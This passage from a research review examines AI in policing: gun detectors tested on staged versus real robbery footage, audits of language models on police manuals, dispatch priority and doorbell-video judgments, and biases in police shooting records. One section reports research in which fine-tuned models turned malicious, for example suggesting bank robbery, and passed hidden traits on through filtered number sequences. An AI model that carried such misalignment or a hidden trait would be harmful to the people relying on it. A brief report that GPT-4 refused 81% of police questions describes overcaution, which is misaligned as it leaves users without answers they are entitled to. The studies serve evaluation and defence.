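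Poor image quality is probably not the only reason these detectors do worse on real footage. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) tested a standard detector, YOLOv3, on 300 images from YouTube clips of shooting practice, a collection that also supplied some of its training images. It scored 61.4 on the original images, 51.9 on darkened copies and 46.9 on copies at half the size. On 300 images from MGD, a source it had never trained on, it scored 20.1. Changing the source therefore lowered the score much more than simulated darkness or distance did separately, even though the new images were also staged.

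The two CCTV-Gun protocols also used different test images. The within-source test on UCF used 185 frames, while the cross-source test used all 1,616. If frames from one robbery were in both the training and test portions, the within-source scores are too high, because frames half a second apart are nearly identical. The labels also differ between sources. The researchers counted the shotguns in USRT as background, so a detector trained on USRT learned to ignore them.

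So the benchmark shows that these two staged collections were a poor substitute for this real one, but not that acting was the reason. The reason matters to a police force because better cameras would help if the main cause is low resolution, but would change little if it is how actors move and hold a gun. Some of the low resolution arises because the UCF videos are reduced copies, as Lim and colleagues note, and detectors might do better on the originals. Someone could separate the two causes by reducing the staged images to UCF's size and quality, training on them again and measuring how much of the gap remains.

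### Detectors that also use body pose

When a gun is only a few pixels wide, a person's posture may be easier to see than the gun. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues built a detector based on this idea. Existing software finds 25 points on each person's body, such as the elbows and wrists. The detector then crops the area around each hand and passes it to a network trained to tell hands with guns from hands without. In the full version, a second network receives a stick figure of the same side of the body, and the system combines the features from both networks to decide whether the hand holds a gun.

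Adding the stick figure raised average precision from 79.1 to 83.9 on the YouTube images and from 24.7 to 34.7 on MGD. These scores use a more lenient rule for overlapping boxes than CCTV-Gun does. The stick figure also led to more false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that on MGD, the detector found 101 of 300 handguns instead of 61, and drew 11 false boxes instead of 2. On the YouTube images, it found 249 of 297 instead of 219, and drew 22 false boxes instead of 6. In one example, a man's posture and an object in his right hand misled the version with the stick figure, while the version without it got every hand in the picture right.

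A detector can learn to rely on pose instead of the gun itself because of where its training images came from. They showed a man in a few shooting poses, people at shooting practice, and shooting animations from the video game *Watch Dogs 2*. Hardly anyone in such scenes stretches out an arm without holding a gun. A detector that learned to treat an outstretched arm as a gun would do well on these images, but would raise an alarm when someone held out a phone to film the police. It could also miss a robber who kept the pistol against his leg.

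Unlike a white background, a shooting stance is real evidence of a gun, but how much weight it deserves depends on how many people are armed. Suppose 90% of armed people and 1% of unarmed people take such a stance. If half of the people in the training images are armed, a person in the stance has a 99% chance of having a gun. If one in 1,000 people who pass the camera is armed, which would still be a lot for most places, the chance is about 8%.

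Pose detectors also depend more on actors posing realistically. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues did not use the Seville mock attack because they thought its poses were unnatural for a real attack.

### Synthetic training images

A game engine can show an armed person from any angle and in any light without anyone carrying a gun. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) describes simulated people with rifles, pistols, machetes and axes, which would be difficult to arrange in real life. *Use of Custom Videogame Dataset and YOLO Model for Accurate Handgun Detection* took its training images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In principle, a developer could use the same tools to fill the gaps that lead to false alarms, for instance by matching every character who holds a pistol with an otherwise identical character who holds a phone in the same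 pose. The Seville set does little of this, as it has nine types of gun and only one smartphone.

The main doubt is whether a model trained on rendered images can handle real ones. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) used general images rather than guns and found that rendered images could only partly replace real ones. Adding less than 10% of real images to a purely synthetic training set halved the error rate, and adding more reduced it further. Adding many synthetic images to a real training set had no clear effect on test accuracy. The benefit of real images fits the CCTV-Gun results, where training on 1,435 real frames raised scores from below 12 to between 43 and 57.

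Newer methods use image generators instead of game engines. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 types of military vehicle and at most 24 real training pictures of each. The researchers adapted a generator to each type, used the generated pictures to train a recent detector, RF-DETR, and tested it on 449 real photographs. The generated pictures improved detection. But a tank in a photograph from the web is far easier to detect than a pistol 16 pixels wide, so the result may not carry over to footage of robberies.

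### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The CCTV-Gun scores are from 2023, and both detectors and data have improved since. In *FiDaSS*, Regio and Manssour (2025) published 7,450 labeled frames from 291 videos of real scenes, about four times as many videos as CCTV-Gun took from UCF. They believe this is the largest real-world collection of its kind. They also complain that the field has no common benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how well any detector would work in practice.

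Two recent gun detectors were tested on images from the same datasets used to train them. *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26* (2026) used one of the newest detectors, but trained and evaluated it on the same two datasets. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (July 2026) reports that no public model for detecting weapons in surveillance video was robust enough to reuse. It therefore trained a new model on 14,336 images from two public collections and tested it on 2,191 images from the same collections. A high score on a within-source test like these, such as the 92 that the 2023 detectors reached on MGD, does not show how well a detector works on footage from other sources.

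*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) reports that existing methods often perform poorly in real settings, and that models built to recognise actions in video are poor at finding guns. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in unfamiliar settings, distinguishes three faults. A detector may fail to pick out the part of the image with the gun, confuse the gun with a phone, or recognise the gun but give it the wrong confidence. A vendor can partly correct the third fault by changing the confidence cut-off, but that doesn't help if the detector never picked out the gun.

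No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the decisive CCTV-Gun comparison by training current detectors only on staged or synthetic images and testing them on real attacks. The gap has probably narrowed, because detectors can now start from much larger pretrained image models than the COCO-trained ones of 2023, and those models were trained on far more blurry footage. That is a guess based on general progress, and it concerns only the detection of guns that are present. Almost every UCF frame contains a handgun, so even a high score on that footage would be little evidence of how often a detector raises a false alarm in a school corridor where nobody is armed.

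## How language models handle police decisions

Companies that sell language models rarely disclose the text and images they trained them on, and outside auditors can change only the questions they ask a commercial chatbot. An outside audit can therefore show that a model fails without showing which data caused the failure. CCTV-Gun, by contrast, could retrain its detectors on different footage and compare the results.

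### Questions from police manuals

In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether general-purpose models know how police are supposed to act. Their test, Police Action Scenarios, has 75 questions with reference answers, drawn from 1,602 Korean National Police Agency manuals that they split into 8,348 entries. Three models had to answer as an officer preparing for a shift, with no documents to consult. The paper identifies them only as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, without version numbers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the age of the other two is unclear.

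Language models and police experts scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Reference answers | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

The models' answers were about as clear as the manuals, so an officer could not have recognized an unreliable answer by its style. In one example, the answers had no factual errors but left out the manual's procedure and its warnings about legal risks such as unlawful arrest.

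The comparison favors the reference answers, because the automated judge had them in its prompt as the standard. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with the experts' (correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on the five measures that the researchers kept). Scores for particular kinds of work mean little, because they can rest on very few questions (only three of the 75 were about emergency calls).

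The models may have been trained on very little Korean police material. Giving them the relevant manual entry with each question would have shown whether they lacked the information or misused it.

### Emergency calls

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models' decisions rather than their knowledge. They gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked how urgently police should respond. The models, the newest from early 2026, included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the prompt, the researchers defined five priority levels, from "OMEGA" (no officer needed) to "ECHO" (the most urgent), and told the model to judge only by the incident.

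Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. In the race scenarios, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and did not mention race in the other. In the religion scenarios, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the gender scenarios, a woman replaced a man. Each model classified each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers.

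In six scenarios with violence under way, such as a stabbing or a street fight, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, where the call left the right priority unclear, the average change was 0.207 levels. Both figures are averages over the eleven models, and the effects went in both directions.

| Call | Detail | Change in English | Change in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
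| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | Islamic dress or Muslim name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Islamic dress or Muslim name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Man behaves aggressively outside a bar | Described as Black | +0.116 | +0.062 |
| Man follows the caller home | Described as Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |

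The two Mandarin results for race were not statistically significant. The tests also probably overstate the significance of the results, because many of the 30 runs were near copies of one another. The runs used ten opening and closing phrases three times each, and the researchers had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible.

The models treated the call as less urgent when the man following the caller was described as Black. Guey and colleagues cite research in which human dispatchers treated calls about Black suspects as more urgent, which counts against the explanation that the models learned from biased dispatchers. They suggest that companies may have over-corrected for race in safety training, but say they cannot tell from their data whether this happened. Another possibility is that the models responded to the man being described at all, whatever his race. A version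 of the call that described him as white would have tested this.

Averages also hide large differences between models. In the monument scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, while most models changed it little. Across all scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 changed its answers by an average of 0.269 levels and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.033. A dispatch centre could therefore avoid much of this bias by choosing a different model, but it would also have to check that the model's answers are appropriate, because a model that sent officers urgently to every call would score zero for bias. It would also need to run the test in every language its callers use, because the effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the effect of race about half as large.

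Fine-tuning on past dispatch records might not help with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress incidents correctly but only 83% of the others. The labels in those records are therefore likely to be less accurate for the kinds of call where guidance would help a model most.

### Home-camera videos

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) uses 928 short videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras posted in 2019 on Neighbors, an app for sharing such clips with people nearby. Annotators found a theft or an attempted break-in in 39.4% of the videos. The researchers tested GPT-4 (the vision preview), Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

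Each model received up to ten frames and was told they showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". It then had to answer either whether a crime was happening or whether someone should call the police. The table gives the share of answers that were a clear yes.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
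| Call the police, in videos where annotators found no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time. Its percentages exclude these refusals, so they may not reflect what it would have recommended in those cases.

A model that finds no crime in a video but recommends calling the police isn't always contradicting itself, because a person in the video may look likely to commit one. But Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for videos without a crime as for videos with one. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, the rates were 45.1% and 45.4%. Gemini was about as likely to recommend calling the police on someone who came to the door and left at once as on a thief.

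False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If 1,000 doorbell videos included ten crimes, a model with Gemini's rates would recommend calling the police for five or six of the crimes and about 381 of the 990 harmless visits. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since people tend to post clips that already worried them, and an ordinary delivery would probably look less suspicious.

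The models' recommendations also depended on where the owner had recorded the video, although the prompt didn't give the location. Jain and colleagues fitted a linear model that controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's apparent skin tone and gender, and the age, income and housing of the area. The estimated chance that GPT-4 would recommend calling the police was 31 percentage points lower in a neighbourhood with only white residents than in one with no white residents. For Gemini, it was 16 points lower. Dark skin did not raise the chance for any of the three models.

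This result is not clear-cut. When annotators had found a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police *more* often in majority-white neighbourhoods (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%). The factors in the linear model explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the recommendations, and they did not include clothing, facial expressions or objects in the picture, any of which could differ between neighbourhoods. Checking for skin tone alone would have missed a difference between neighbourhoods, but the study does not show what in the images produced it.

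### Unusual objects in a picture

A vision-language model can also answer from what it has learned about the world instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images of familiar things with one change, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025.

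The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered images was 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Their accuracy was 2% on images of animals with an extra leg. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

In a separate check, a simple classifier that used only the output of the models' image-processing parts got 95% accuracy on the leg-counting task. Those parts therefore do not seem to be the main problem. The language part of the models apparently overrode the information they provided. Instructing the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38%, which suggests that the surroundings contribute to the error.

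Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which uses altered images to test, for example, whether an object is present, found that models still systematically answered according to expectation. Showing them the original and altered images together sometimes helped but did not reliably solve the problem.

A model could make the same kind of error if shown a man running from police at night with a phone in his hand. In news reports and crime fiction, a man in that situation often has a gun, so the model might report a gun. It might also miss a real pistol held by an elderly woman at a bus stop. These are inferences, because neither test included weapons. The error rate would probably be lower with a phone, because people often hold phones, and reporting one would not contradict anything as firmly established as the number of legs on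 a chicken.

Jain and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who gave models AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes. The models were more likely to mention violence and nonexistent weapons when the picture showed a Black man. A police force could run a similar test on its own footage by changing only the object in someone's hand.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples

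Researchers can study the effect of training data by training copies of the same model on different examples and comparing them. Usually they *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

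Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. An automated grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

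All the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked how to get cash quickly, one copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The original model's safety training made no meaningful difference.

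The researchers also found the effect with *reinforcement learning*, a method that never shows the model a bad answer. Instead, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores each one. The researchers set the grader to reward wrong answers, and one model then referred to having a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to produce some misalignment. For insecure code, it took 75%.

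### Why the effect spreads

A model trained on bad advice about cars could learn at least two rules, "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice". Nothing in the training examples favors the narrower rule, just as nothing in the 1,000 invented police encounters favored the weapon rule over the command rule. The model's earlier training may make the broader rule easier to learn.

Wang and colleagues looked for this earlier learning inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that grew stronger in the misaligned models was also strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models,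 such answers became less frequent. They concluded that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones because those characters make bad advice more likely.

Later work broadly supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four models with public weights. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text linked to these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning on bad data. Fine-tuning engaged it in proportion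 to the intent behind the examples, even when their text was identical. In that experiment, which used one model, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects strengthened the effect.

Screening the training examples may not be enough to prevent the effect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A vendor that uses one model to write fictional police encounters for training another could pass on a fault that no one would find by reading those encounters.

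### Doubts about its size and its cure

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found a low rate in Qwen2.5-32B, though the misaligned answers covered many subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

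Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data can suppress misalignment caused by bad advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, with general chat making up half of each training set. Only one of the six models was significantly misaligned, at 18% ± 8 points. But Wang and colleagues found that 25% bad health advice was enough to affect GPT-4o, so no single proportion seems safe for all models and kinds of data.

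Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the misalignment from their insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found something similar in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it again.

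Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than researchers had claimed. However, they reproduced the original effect, so their result casts more doubt on the cure than on the effect. They also studied one small model, whereas Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and different data.

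### A model fine-tuned on police decisions

None of these experiments used police decisions, so for policing they are mainly a reason to test more widely. Fine-tuning a model on shooting files may change more than its answers about shootings. Testing it on held-out shooting files could not reveal a change in how it sorts emergency calls or writes reports.

Training a model on mistaken police decisions might make it malicious, but this is conjecture. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong legal advice had this effect, and subtle errors had a stronger effect than obvious ones. A "justified" label on an unjustified shooting is also a wrong answer about law, and the error would often be subtle.

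But an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun doesn't mean to shoot an unarmed person, and intent seems to matter. Material written by people also had a weaker effect than the artificial advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written material, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start.

The share of wrong labels also matters. At least 12.8% of the people in Page's Los Angeles County data were unarmed, about half the share of bad health advice that affected GPT-4o. Not every shooting of an unarmed person is unlawful, so the share of wrong labels could be lower. Even a low share may have some effect. Wang and colleagues found that the internal pattern linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still passed their misalignment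 test.

A milder kind of spread seems more plausible. If officers in the training files often treated reaching into a pocket as a threat, the model might describe the same movement as threatening when it drafts a report, or give a higher priority to a call that mentions it. This could result from the same kind of similarity that carried the error about phones over to wallets in the invented example, without the model taking on a villainous character.

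A developer could test for both kinds of spread by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same encounters, one with the officers' decisions as labels and the other with corrected labels. The answers would need to be similar in length, because of what Rao and colleagues found. The developer would then give both copies the same emergency calls, report-writing tasks and unrelated questions. If only the copy trained on the officers' labels changed, the labels would be the likely cause. If both changed equally, the cause would more likely be the subject matter or format of the training files, and correcting the labels would not help.

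## What police records leave out

The police shooting records that a developer could most easily obtain to train a system cover only people whom police killed. They leave out shots that missed, even though an officer who fires and misses has made the same decision as one who kills. They also leave out every encounter in which an officer could have fired but didn't, and a system would need many such cases to learn when to hold fire.

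### Databases of people killed

The Washington Post began the best-known American database in 2015. Mentch (2019), in *On Racial Disparities in Recent Fatal Police Shootings*, notes that it contains only fatal shootings, so it omits people who survived being shot and people whom police killed by other means. Its count of fatal shootings was still more complete than that of the FBI's Supplemental Homicide Report. The Post listed 515 from the start of 2016 to July, while the FBI had 439 for the whole year.

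The FBI began a broader data collection in 2019. It asks departments about deaths, serious injuries and any shot that an officer fires at a person, so it should include people whom officers wounded or missed. But departments choose whether to take part, and the collection does not cover encounters in which officers held fire and no one was killed or seriously injured.

Deaths are also an uneven sample of shootings. Clark, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Police Racially Biased in the Decision to Shoot?*, collected records from eight local jurisdictions for 2010 to 2017 and found that Black people whom police shot were less likely to die than white people whom police shot. In an invented example, if police shot 100 people of each race, and 40 of the Black people and 50 of the white people died, a database of deaths would contain more white people than Black people, although police had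 shot equal numbers. Clark and colleagues' model of biased policing predicts that police shoot at Black people more often and that a smaller share of the Black people they shoot die.

Even whether the person was armed is disputed, though it seems the easiest fact to record. Mentch did not use this information, because it was often unclear whether someone listed as "armed" with a phone or a tape measure had presented it as a weapon or was just carrying it. He also cites critics who found that at least four people listed as "unarmed" had attacked officers with objects such as a metal pole.

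### What a model can learn from deaths alone

About 57% of the people in the Post's database had a gun, according to Wang and Fan (2021), in *US Fatal Police Shooting Analysis and Prediction*. This does not show how likely police are to shoot someone who has a gun. That probability is

people with guns whom police shot / all people with guns whom police encountered

and the database contains only part of the top line and nothing of the bottom one. Suppose police killed 57 people with guns. If they had encountered 570 such people, they killed one in ten, and if they had encountered 57,000, they killed one in a thousand. The 57 files would look the same either way.

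If a model were trained only on these files to predict whether an officer fires, every training case would be labeled "fired". Training could reduce the loss to almost zero by making the model predict "fired" for every input, including a child holding an ice cream.

Such files can still support other predictions. Wang and Fan predicted each state's yearly rate of fatal shootings from its violent crime, gun ownership, land area and the year it joined the United States. Their best model's errors were 28% as large as those from always guessing the average, compared with 90% for a simple linear model. But they treated each of five years in a state as a separate case and split these cases between training and testing. A state's land area and year of joining never change, so they can identify the state, and a model trained on Texas in 2016 and 2018 could use those years' rates to predict the rate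 for 2017. That may be good enough for forecasting next year's shootings in Texas, but it is poor evidence about what causes them. Testing the model on states left out of training would have shown how much its accuracy depended on having other years from the same state.

They also tried to predict the race of the person killed from details such as age, weapon and whether the person was fleeing. The best model had a precision of 59%, not much better than the roughly 50% from always guessing "white". They concluded that there was no racial discrimination in these shootings, but that does not follow from the model's low precision. Suppose police meet Black and white people in the same kinds of encounter, but kill 2% of the Black people and 1% of the white people in each kind. The Black and white people killed would then have the same mix of ages, weapons and behaviour, so a model could not use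 those details to guess anyone's race, even though being Black doubled the risk of being killed.

A better-known paper made a related mistake. Johnson and colleagues (2019) examined fatal shootings, found that most of the people killed were white, and concluded that police were not biased against minorities. The political scientists Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo replied that this would follow only if police encountered white and minority people in equal numbers. Suppose police meet 1,000 white people and kill ten, and meet 200 Black people and kill five. Two-thirds of the dead are white, but the risk of being killed is 1% for white people and 2.5% for Black people. The 2019 paper has since been retracted, according to Mummolo's CV (2024).

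Researchers can try to supply the missing comparison group from outside figures, but the result depends on which figures they choose. Mentch took 1,427 fatal shootings and simulated what would have happened if each person killed had been a random resident of the county. Police had killed more than twice as many Black people as the simulation predicted. When he used the racial mix of local arrests instead, the disparity was much smaller. Residents are a poor comparison group if some of them rarely meet the police. Arrests are closer to the encounters that could lead to a shooting, but police decide whom to arrest, so a bias in arrests would make a bias in shootings look smaller.

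### Houston's arrests

For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer (2016) looked for the missing cases in police files. He first gathered reports on 1,316 shootings between 2000 and 2015 from ten cities and counties in Texas, Florida and California, including those in which officers fired and missed. Research assistants read the reports, which were often more than 50 pages long, and recorded 65 details of each shooting. A separate team later repeated the work as a check.

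Fryer also wanted encounters in which Houston officers might lawfully have fired but did not. He asked the police department for similar data on all its arrests, and it estimated that this would take 375 years. So he chose five kinds of arrest in which deadly force was more likely to be justified:

- attempted capital murder of a public safety officer
- aggravated assault on a public safety officer
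- resisting arrest
- evading arrest
- interfering in an arrest

He took a random tenth of these case numbers for each year, which gave 16,000 arrests, and then a random tenth of those. His assistants spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of the remaining files and recorded 290 details.

Black people were 27% less likely to be shot at than people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, after controlling for the people involved, the encounter, any weapon and the year, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. Fryer also compared shootings with about 4,500 incidents in which Houston officers had fired a Taser, and found that Black people were 31% less likely than others to be shot with a gun instead of a Taser. According to the officers' own reports from all ten places, officers were 47% less likely to fire before being attacked if the suspect was Black.

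For lesser force, the results went the other way. In New York's stop-and-frisk records, Black and Hispanic people were over 50% more likely than white people to experience some force. Controlling for 125 details reduced the odds ratio to about 1.18 for Black people and 1.12 for Hispanic people (1 means no difference from white people). In a national survey of people who had dealt with police, the odds ratio for Black people was 2.8 after controls.

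Fryer warns that departments willing to share their files may be unusual, and that officers may describe events inaccurately. After police in Chicago shot Laquan McDonald, they reported that he had lunged at an officer with a knife, but a dashboard camera showed him walking away.

The Houston arrests are better training data than shootings alone, but a developer who used them would face three problems. The first is that the arrests overlap little with the shootings. About 95% of the people in the sampled arrests had no weapon, compared with 21% of those in the shooting files. If the sample had about 1,600 arrests, only about 80 involved an armed person whom officers did not shoot, and a system would have to learn from those cases when to hold fire against someone with a weapon.

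The sampling also exaggerates how often officers shoot. Among people in the combined data who were neither Black nor Hispanic, 46% had been in a shooting, because Fryer used all the shootings but only about one in 100 of the relevant arrests. Giving each sampled arrest a weight of 100 would reduce the 46% to less than 1%. A model that reports the probability of a shooting needs this correction, but a comparison between races does not, as long as the sampling treated every race alike.

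The third problem is that the shooting files and arrest files were different kinds of document, written by different people for different purposes. A language model trained on the raw text could take a shortcut and learn to tell them apart by length or headings. It would then pass a held-out test without having learned anything about threats.

### Guns drawn in Dallas

A drawn gun is better evidence that an officer considered shooting. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?* (Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared 207 shootings by Dallas police with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns but did not fire. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. In these incidents, Black people were less likely to be shot than white people.

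An article in The Conversation gives figures for a Dallas sample with fewer shootings. Officers shot 11 of 250 white suspects (4.4%), 22 of 476 Latino suspects (4.6%) and 23 of 1,005 Black suspects (2.3%), though the article reports that the racial differences were not statistically significant. They fired at 23% of suspects who had a firearm and 1% of those who were unarmed, a comparison that a database of deaths could not provide.

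The result for race depends on whether officers drew their guns equally readily on everyone. If they drew on Black people with less reason, the Dallas files would contain many Black suspects whom officers were never likely to shoot. Suppose officers would not have drawn on 480 of the 1,005 Black suspects if those people had been white, and that they shot none of the 480. The 23 they did shoot would then be 4.4% of the other 525, the same share as for white suspects. That would be a very large bias, affecting almost half of the Black suspects. Dallas records from 2017 give some evidence against such a bias, since officers were no more or less likely to draw on Black suspects when the comparison was limited to arrests and cases of active aggression. But that comparison also covers only people police had already decided to confront.

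A system would also learn very different behavior from each of the two Dallas samples. In one, officers fired in 11% of the incidents, and in the other, they fired at 3% of the suspects. Without knowing how the researchers selected the cases, a developer could not tell which figure, if either, was typical of incidents in which officers drew their guns.

In some incidents, several officers face the same person and only some of them fire. Such an incident would give a developer both a "fired" and a "did not fire" label for nearly the same input. Officers' decisions in these incidents can depend on what their colleagues do, so a system would need to know who else was there and whether anyone had already fired.

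### How biased stops can hide biased force

The Houston and Dallas files cover only people police had already decided to deal with. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that if race affected that decision, comparisons within the files are misleading, even with good statistical controls.

In this invented example, police see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people who behave in the same ways. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, such as assaulting someone, and officers stop all of them. Another 50 in each group are doing something ambiguous, such as walking away quickly, and officers stop them only if they are Black.

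| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for serious behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 20 | 24 |
| Stopped for ambiguous behaviour | 0 | 50 |
| Force used in those stops | 0 | 3 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 20% | 18% |
| Force as a share of everyone seen | 2% | 2.7% |

Officers use more force against Black people whose behavior is serious, and they also use force on three Black people they would have left alone if those people had been white. Yet the records show less force per stop against Black people, because most of the 50 extra stops were mild. A system trained on these records with race but not behavior as an input would predict a lower risk of force for Black people. This resembles the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth found for searches.

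Officers used force in 27 of the 150 stops of Black people. If everyone had been white, officers would not have stopped 50 of these people, so they would have used no force against them. They would have used force 20 times in total, so seven of the 27 uses of force, or 26%, were due to race. Taken at face value, the records would instead suggest that officers were slightly lenient, because using force in 20% of all 150 stops would mean using it 30 times.

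Knox and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to data on police stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, which Fryer had also analysed. An analysis that ignores bias in whom police stop implies that they handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate is about 56,000. The estimated share of discriminatory cases among all uses of force against Black and Hispanic people rises from 10% to 39%.

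These estimates depend on assumptions that the records cannot confirm:

- Police record every encounter in which they use force.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in stops that they make because of race.
- Once the analysis accounts for recorded details such as place and time, officers meet white and minority people in equivalent circumstances.

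The last assumption is the most doubtful. Knox and colleagues point out that other studies of these records also need it, and that without it the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful, but they do not claim that it is true. They also had to rely on earlier research for the share of minority stops that were due to race, which they give as 32% for Black people and 35% for Hispanic people, close to the one-third in the example above. They later published a *Corrigendum* about the estimates that used these figures and an *Erratum* about the wording of one result.

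### Replies to the objection

Fryer anticipated part of this criticism. Officers have little choice about whom they meet when a dispatcher sends them to a robbery, but much more when they stop people on the street. If biased stops were distorting his Houston results, the racial difference in shootings should vary with the type of call, and he found no significant variation. This is some reassurance about shootings, many of which began with a violent crime, but it is weak because dividing a few hundred shootings by type of call leaves groups so small that only a large difference would show up. The test also does not remove officers' discretion over the comparison cases. Officers can charge someone with "resisting" or "interfering" after a minor scuffle, and if they did so more readily with Black people, the Houston arrests would contain extra Black suspects who were never close to being shot.

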